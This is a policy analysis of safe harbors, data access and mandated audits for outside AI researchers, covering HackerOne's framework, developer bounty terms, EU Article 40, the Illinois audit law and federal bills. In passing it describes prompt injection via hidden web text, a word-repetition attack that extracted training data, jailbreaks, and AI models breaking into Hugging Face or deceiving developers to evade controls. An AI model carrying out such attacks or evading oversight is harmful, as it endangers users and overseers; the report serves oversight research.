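For the next cycle, the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). None of these is for AI trustworthiness research, so any new protection would have to come from one of the ten classes now open for comment. The Office's overview does not list all ten or indicate whether one covers AI research. Supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026, and opponents by 22 February 2027.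 Any exemption would last from October 2027 to October 2030.

An AI exemption would probably make little difference to people who only send prompts. It would matter more to researchers who need to get past encryption, for example to examine a model inside a device they own.

### HackerOne's framework

In 2025, Longpre and many of the same colleagues published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, programmes at every large developer to receive the reports and offer a legal safe harbor to the people who send them, and a shared body to pass each report to all the companies it affects. Someone who found an attack that worked on five companies' models would then need to write only one report.

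HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, has taken up part of this and cites the paper as one basis for its wording. On 20 January 2026, it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The promise covers research on an AI system's flaws and unintended outcomes as well as its security. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts the promise exempts such research from conflicting terms of service. The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical safeguards, and to make the researcher's good faith known, on request, if someone else sues.

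The student testing in Zulu would be better off under this promise, but not fully protected. The promise does not explicitly commit the company to restoring a suspended account. The student could argue that the company had waived the rule it was enforcing, but the company would have no set deadline to answer, and nobody outside it would review the decision. The protection also applies only if the student reports the findings to the company while its programme is active. The research must also serve mainly to make the system or its users safer. A study of self-harm advice fits that condition well, but Southen's work fits it less well, because a company might describe an investigation of copying as preparation for a lawsuit.

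In guidance that addresses one of the main complaints from 2024, HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. But these principles are in HackerOne's explanation of its safe harbors, not in the short promise itself, so it is unclear how much they would help a researcher in court.

It is hard to tell which companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. The launch announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but did not identify any company that had made the promise. In the version of Anthropic's bug bounty policy dated 7 May 2026, the field that records whether the safe harbor applies is blank, which suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic had not adopted it. OpenAI runs its safety bounty through Bugcrowd, a competing platform, so it would have to copy the wording instead of switching on a setting.

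### Current terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

By February 2025, nearly a year after the open letter, Stanford HAI had found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The leading companies have since become more willing to receive reports about their models' behaviour, but their published promises have not expanded as quickly.

Anthropic's policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers from its public bug bounty, but invites people who find such problems to email the details to a separate address. Much as in 2024, Anthropic promises not to sue people who, in its "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The policy also tells researchers not to disclose a flaw to anyone until they have written confirmation from the company, which is a familiar rule for flaws in Anthropic's servers. Researchers who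 email a jailbreak have no clear promise of protection, even though Anthropic has asked for such reports.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not traditional security flaws. It rewards people who show, for example, that hidden text on a web page can take over a user's AI agent and make it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. This is progress, since two years earlier researchers had hardly anywhere to send such a report, but the programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks. Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's general disclosure page includes a promise not to sue or suspend researchers, so a researcher has to look for the 2024 promise in each programme's detailed rules.

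OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks, in private campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made the model answer five dangerous biology questions. Accepted applicants had permission to attack the model but had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings. Secrecy about whether anyone succeeded, or how long it took, keeps officials from learning how good the safeguard is, though it is sensible to keep the successful prompt itself secret when the subject is biological weapons.

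| | Does it cover jailbreaks? | Promise not to sue | Promise about accounts | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Yes | Yes | Appeal and reinstatement | Not the company alone |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Yes | Yes | Exemption from conflicting terms, but no explicit promise on bans | Company and researcher together, according to HackerOne's guidance |
| Anthropic's bug bounty, May 2026 | No; reports go to a separate address | For security research within the policy | None | Anthropic |
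| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Only in private campaigns | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |

Google's reward programme for AI flaws, which began in October 2025, also excludes jailbreaks. The companies have a practical reason to exclude them, because anyone can produce jailbreaks in large numbers, and a developer that paid for each one would spend its time sorting through trivial reports, such as those of rude answers. But a company can decline to pay for a report and still promise not to punish the person who sends it, and the 2024 proposal called only for that promise.

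### The precedent in software security

Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software once had the same complaints. In 2001 the recording industry threatened the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues over a paper on how to defeat its digital watermarks. Security researchers later won an exemption from section 1201. In 2022, after being lobbied for years, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research.

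Many companies now make similar promises. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty rules. This promise does not bind third parties, but GitHub does not give an affected third party a researcher's name without the researcher's written permission. AI researchers face the same gap in protection when they test an agent that books flights or sends email through another company's service.

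How common such promises are depends on what one counts. HackerOne claims in its guidance that most organisations with a disclosure programme offer a safe harbor. But pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a blog post from a security-testing project, found the platform's standard security safe harbor on only 171 of 590 programmes, or 29%. That figure needs caution because the project keeps its raw data private. Programmes without the standard version may also have their own, as Anthropic does. HackerOne introduced the standard version in 2022 and now turns it on by default for new programmes. Companies must opt in to the AI version, so it will probably spread more slowly.

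The Justice Department's policy also leaves gaps for AI research. It protects people who test for a "security flaw or vulnerability", but a chatbot that gives worse medical advice to women doesn't have a security flaw in the usual sense. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw it. The department said in 2024 that it was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws.

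A security researcher can often buy a program, install it on a home computer and attack it for months without the maker knowing. Whatever the law says, a closed AI model runs on the developer's machines, and the developer sees every prompt and can suspend the researcher's account. A promise not to sue would have given Felten most of what he needed, but the student also needs continued access to the model. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers liked Meta's Llama models partly because nobody could suspend an account for testing a downloaded copy.

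The practice of delayed disclosure seems to carry over to AI research. In 2023 a team including Google DeepMind researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print fragments of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published. But the team had the backing of a large company, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a student.

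### Article 40 and the right to platform data

A safe harbor removes a threat to researchers, but the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by giving them a legal claim on a company's data. Article 40 of the Act applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The article creates two rights. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including some at nonprofits, can ask for data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts. Vetted researchers can also get internal data to study risks to society, such as those from how a platform recommends posts to teenagers. To be vetted, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator,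 which sends the request to the platform. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator then decides.

That procedure takes the decision away from the company under study, which neither the 2024 proposal nor HackerOne's framework fully does. The law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but researchers had to wait more than two years to apply for internal data, until the detailed rules came into force on 29 October 2025.

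The right to public data started earlier and met resistance. The European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers. The Commission objected, among other things, that X's terms of service forbade eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. In October 2025 it also preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made access so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data.

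On this record, a legal right backed by fines can override terms of service that restrict research, which a voluntary promise cannot do. But a company that resists can delay the benefit for years, and a study of an AI model may be out of date in months.

Article 40 would also need changes to be useful for frontier models. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. It also gives researchers access to data but no permission to attack a system. A vetted researcher might ask for records of how often a chatbot had refused questions about self-harm in each language, but would have no right to send it 3,000 hostile prompts. Data access and permission to test would work well together, because researchers could use the company's records to study what happens to real users and hostile prompts to find out what could happen.

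### Objections to safe harbors

Developers worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal safe harbor depends on what people do, not on what they call themselves. Someone who steals data or sells an exploit has broken the rules and has no protection when a court reviews the facts afterwards. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, since a company seldom needs to sue quickly.

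That argument is less convincing for accounts, because a company has to decide about them while an attack may be under way. Suppose a developer suspends 1,000 accounts for seeking dangerous help, 20 of them belonging to researchers, and every user appeals. If the reviewers reinstate all the researchers but also believe 2% of the other 980 users, about 20 impostors would get their accounts back, as many as the researchers. That is a serious risk with models as good at hacking as Fable 5. Approving researchers before they start avoids much of this risk, because impostors would have to deceive a university first. A developer can also keep the classifiers that block dangerous answers running on researchers' accounts, so that an impostor who kept an account would still have to get past them.

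Another objection is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic reserves the right to change its policy at any time, although flaws that researchers have already reported stay under the old version. A company that has switched on HackerOne's AI safe harbor needs HackerOne's staff to switch it off, which makes withdrawal slightly harder. Neither provision would protect a researcher who is halfway through a six-month study when the terms change.

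Legislation would be more durable. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case to Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), three months after the open letter. Congress has already restricted standard contracts in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids clauses that forbid customers to post honest reviews. A similar law could void clauses that forbid good-faith safety tests, and could also bar companies from closing an account solely because its owner ran one. The ban on closing accounts would be harder to enforce, because a company can usually find another reason to close one.

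The last objection is that permission to test a public model gives no access to anything else. This is true, so a safe harbor would help only with studies that customers can already carry out, such as tests for bias, dangerous advice and weak safeguards. For those studies, it would cost the developer little beyond handling appeals.

### Data on suspensions and appeals

Developers have most of the missing evidence. Without naming anyone, each could publish every quarter how many accounts it suspended for trying to bypass safeguards, how many account holders said they were doing research, how many appealed, how long the decisions took and how many accounts it restored. These figures would show whether suspension is a common problem or researchers keep retelling a few bad experiences.

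Researchers could measure how often testing leads to account suspensions without waiting for the companies. A university association could ask 300 people to register their plans, test public models for a year and record every warning and suspension. If none of them lost an account, the true yearly rate of account loss would probably be below about 1%. If 60 of them did, or one in five, researchers' fear of losing access would look reasonable.

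Researchers may avoid suspension by avoiding the riskiest questions, so a low suspension rate would not prove that the terms do no harm. To measure this effect, a developer could take 330 qualified researchers with proposals to test its models and randomly give half of them a signed promise of legal protection and quick reinstatement, while the other half worked under the normal terms. After a year, reviewers who did not know which researchers had received the promise would count the completed studies and rate the seriousness of the problems each study investigated. If the promise raised the completion rate from 30% to 45%, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

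A cheaper comparison could use HackerOne's dated records of each programme's policy, which include a field for the AI safe harbor. Researchers could compare the number of valid AI reports before and after each company adopted the safe harbor with the trend at companies that did not. They would have to allow for the fact that early adopters are probably keener on outside testing and may raise their rewards at the same time. The useful measure is the number of reports that led the company to change something, because a rise in reports of trivial jailbreaks would mean little.

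## Whether outside findings change decisions

Access, computing power, funding and legal protection help outside researchers produce findings, but policy improves only if somebody acts on those findings. In 2026 governments and companies acted on several outside findings within days, although no law required them to. American legislators are now trying to give outside assessment a formal role.

### Findings that led to action

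Governments and companies have acted on outside findings in several cases, though they could have ignored them. The fastest response came after Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, when the American government restricted two models within three days of their release. British ministers wrote to business leaders within eight days of Mythos Preview's announcement, citing AISI's tests. OpenAI said it had fixed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI found a universal jailbreak. Within days of complaints from AI researchers, Anthropic dropped its plan to secretly weaken Fable 5 for them.

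The June order was a quick response, but it may have been an overreaction. It shows that outside research can influence a decision, but not that the research made the decision better.

Outside tests have had a less visible effect on legislation, where accidents and warnings from insiders seem to matter more. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to a pending bill after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Another bill would have CAISI track how far AI can improve itself, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. On 13 September, the day after Sam Altman promised to accept embedded evaluators, the Democratic senator Schiff (2026) called independent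 monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He introduced a bill less than three months later.

Outsiders have had more obvious success criticizing draft bills. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and in July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan said they had worked with the advocacy group Public Knowledge to address its criticisms, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI praised the FRONTIER Act's auditing provisions and its narrower limits on state laws. Anton Leicht, who had worried that evaluations lead to nothing, called the new version "a good bill". These critics needed time and expertise, but not access to a model.

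### Findings that did not

It is harder to document when findings are ignored, because hardly anyone announces a decision to ignore them. Nearly a year after the 2024 open letter, no major developer offered researchers a comprehensive safe harbor. Some developers now report less about bias and environmental impact, although outsiders have published detailed evidence on both.

Even official auditors can fail to get the evidence they need. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Auditor General asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an algorithm it used. The agency, which depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer such requests, did not provide credible, complete and timely data, and later audits suffered. A law that gives auditors rights over the organisation using an AI system may therefore achieve little unless it also binds the company that built the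 system.

### The Illinois audit

Unlike the laws on frontier models in California and New York, Illinois's law requires outside audits. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that Illinois may have begun a new phase of AI regulation, in which developers must let third parties verify what they disclose. Cooley compares the audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its strictest rules to large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

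Some important models could fall below the computing threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about a twenty-fourth of the threshold amount, and developers that learn to train models more efficiently could stay below it for longer.

The auditor must have shown that it is competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rule does not stop the developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year.

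The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the act. The act does not explicitly give the auditor the right to test a model. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These security rules are reasonable, but an auditor who has to check thousands of monitoring records without taking notes will probably miss things. Hurel and colleagues recommend agreeing on security controls in advance so that security concerns do not delay safety-critical evaluations.

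The auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. They must also disclose their methods, their conflicts of interest and the kind of information they reviewed. This is an improvement on the outside evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, which contained no information about who had selected and paid the evaluators.

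Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can request access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact what they are shown. The act also exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. Still, the officials who would have to act on an unfavorable audit may know little more about it than the public does.

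A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, and the act does not let the state stop a release because of a bad audit. The fines also give developers a reason to promise less, because they write their own frameworks and could pass every audit by following a weak one.

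Anthropic, which the act is likely to cover, had some influence on the audit clause. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency and a group called Secure AI. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

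### Voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut

California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, lets an organisation ask the state's Government Operations Agency to designate it as an independent verification organization (IVO) if it can demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", as Kalkar and colleagues report. The organisation must have the designation by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an assessment, so neither gives an IVO much leverage over a developer that refuses access.

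Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, offers companies an incentive instead. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which could help them defend a lawsuit. But companies that expect to fail can stay out. The pilot will therefore probably attract safer companies, which will make it hard to tell whether verification made them safer.

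Two other states have moved more slowly. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for assessors, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or their methods went out of date.

### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

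| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Trahan's revision of the July bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | Introduced by Schiff on 3 December | Discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; the only one with a Republican backer |
| Who would assess models | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
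| Standard a model must meet | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |
| What could follow a bad result | The government could block the model | No approval, so no release | The Commerce Secretary could block the model |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The June draft provided for twice-yearly audits by IVOs licensed mainly by CAISI. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) argued for private assessors on the grounds that they would be more agile than a federal regulator. The draft would also have let state attorneys general receive non-public information from the audits, which Illinois officials are not guaranteed.

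The July version kept the six-monthly assessments but gave the licensing to the Commerce Department. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that this version also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, and barred new state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier developers. Another commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would have to report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the industry. This is a sensible precaution, because auditors can gradually become dependent on the industry even if every audit follows the rules.

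Trahan published a summary of the revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision drops the attempt to override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Besides embedding government evaluators, it would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, and CAISI would need a much larger budget to keep qualified staff inside several companies. The MONITOR Act would give assessors' findings the most direct effect on releases, since a model could not go on sale without approval. A shortage of assessors could therefore delay every developer.

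### Money and protection for other researchers

These laws and bills do little for researchers without an official role. Illinois will charge large developers fees, but the money will pay to administer the act. The General Assembly protected whistleblowers inside frontier developers and gave the public a way to report serious incidents, but provided no safe harbor for people who break a model's safeguards to test them.

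The June federal draft would have protected IVOs from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. An unlicensed student who found the same flaw as an IVO would have had no such immunity. Hashim and colleagues mention neither research grants nor a safe harbor in their comparison of the three current proposals. Congress could provide both through separate laws, such as the bill to establish NAIRR and the safe harbor that Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre proposed in 2024.

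### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

Illinois defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the California and New York laws also focus narrowly on the most severe harms.

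Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus gives priority to developers' concerns and neglects harms that already happen more often. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need to know what happens when they use a model for a particular purpose. They might use the same model to draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent assessment. A rejected applicant would learn nothing about that screening from an audit of the model's developer for catastrophic risk.

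The narrow definition also limits which accidents developers must report to Illinois. They have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and most of the act's definition of that term requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, although it did more than most evaluations to change the debate in Congress. By contrast, three of the four kinds of reportable incident in the July version of the FRONTIER Act required no harm.

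The case for concentrating on catastrophes is that assessors are scarce and the worst harms are irreversible. An employer can correct a biased hiring tool and compensate the people it rejected, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Courts and regulators can already investigate discrimination, while few outsiders can examine an unreleased model. Even Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses of AI need no independent assessment, and they cite survey respondents who thought IVOs were most useful where harm would be severe or hard to reverse.

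This is a good reason to audit frontier developers first, but it assumes the same people would do both jobs. Checking whether a benefits system works for disabled applicants takes accessibility experts and disabled people, who would rarely be candidates to inspect a training run. The two kinds of assessment compete more for money and legislators' attention than for staff. They may also need different laws. Outsiders can study many everyday harms through ordinary accounts, so a safe harbor and better disclosure might help that work more than compulsory audits would. For harms that depend on how an organisation uses a model, Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to share information with whoever assesses the finished system. Such information could have helped Michigan's auditors.

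### Whether enough assessors exist

Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely tied to the staff of frontier companies, but give no number, and there seems to be no published count. We can roughly estimate how many people the mandates would need from recent assessments. METR's first assessment inside Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, and Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI will take roughly 100.

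If Illinois's audit requirement covers eight developers, annual audits would need about 5 full-time people at METR's level of effort and 17 at Apollo's. Assessments twice a year, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would double those numbers. The auditing profession could probably supply that many people by 2028, especially if large accounting and consulting firms train staff for the work.

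The requirement that auditors be independent could limit audits more than the number of auditors does. The Illinois act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic counts as one. METR does not accept developers' money, so to do an audit it would have to change that rule, find another funder or work for free. The act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but AI auditing has few.

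Illinois has given the field about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState. The White House is allowing less time. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A developer with only a few weeks to hire will probably turn to an evaluator it already knows, which makes an independent choice less likely.

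If the mandates were extended to everyday uses, and 2,000 AI systems a year each needed an assessment of four person-weeks, the work would occupy about 175 people. California's auditor registry should provide a first count of available auditors, though registration will not prove that an auditor can assess a frontier model.

### Telling whether a mandate works

Officials could check whether mandated audits affect their decisions by writing down what they intend to do about a developer before they read its audit, then recording what they do afterwards. Developers could do the same with their plans to release a model. If the audits hardly ever changed either group's plans, they might still reassure the public, but they would do little for policy. The number of audits, or even of problems found, would not show that a mandate had improved decisions.

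Changing a plan could make it worse, so a panel could review each decision a year later, using the tests and incidents since then to judge whether the official had been too strict, too lenient or about right. The panel would have to count both kinds of error, because a mandate that made officials block every model would prevent some disasters but also block a great deal of harmless use. From January 2029, the Illinois emergency management agency must also publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the act. Researchers could check whether those recommendations draw on audits or only on accidents.

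With perhaps eight Illinois audits a year, it could take a long time to learn whether outside findings change decisions. An experiment with past cases would be faster. Researchers could ask 120 officials to each decide what to do about six earlier models, using only the evidence available at the time. For half of the 720 decisions, the file would include an outside assessment, and for the other half it would include only the developer's account. Researchers would have to choose models whose level of danger experts now agree on.

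If outside assessments raised the share of sound decisions from 60% to 70%, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat less because each official makes several decisions. A third version of the file could add a technical adviser's one-page explanation of the assessment. If officials did better only with the explanation, Leicht would be right that governments are short of people who can interpret evidence. If they chose well in the experiment but not in office, the cause would more likely be weak legal powers or political pressure, which further assessments would not fix.
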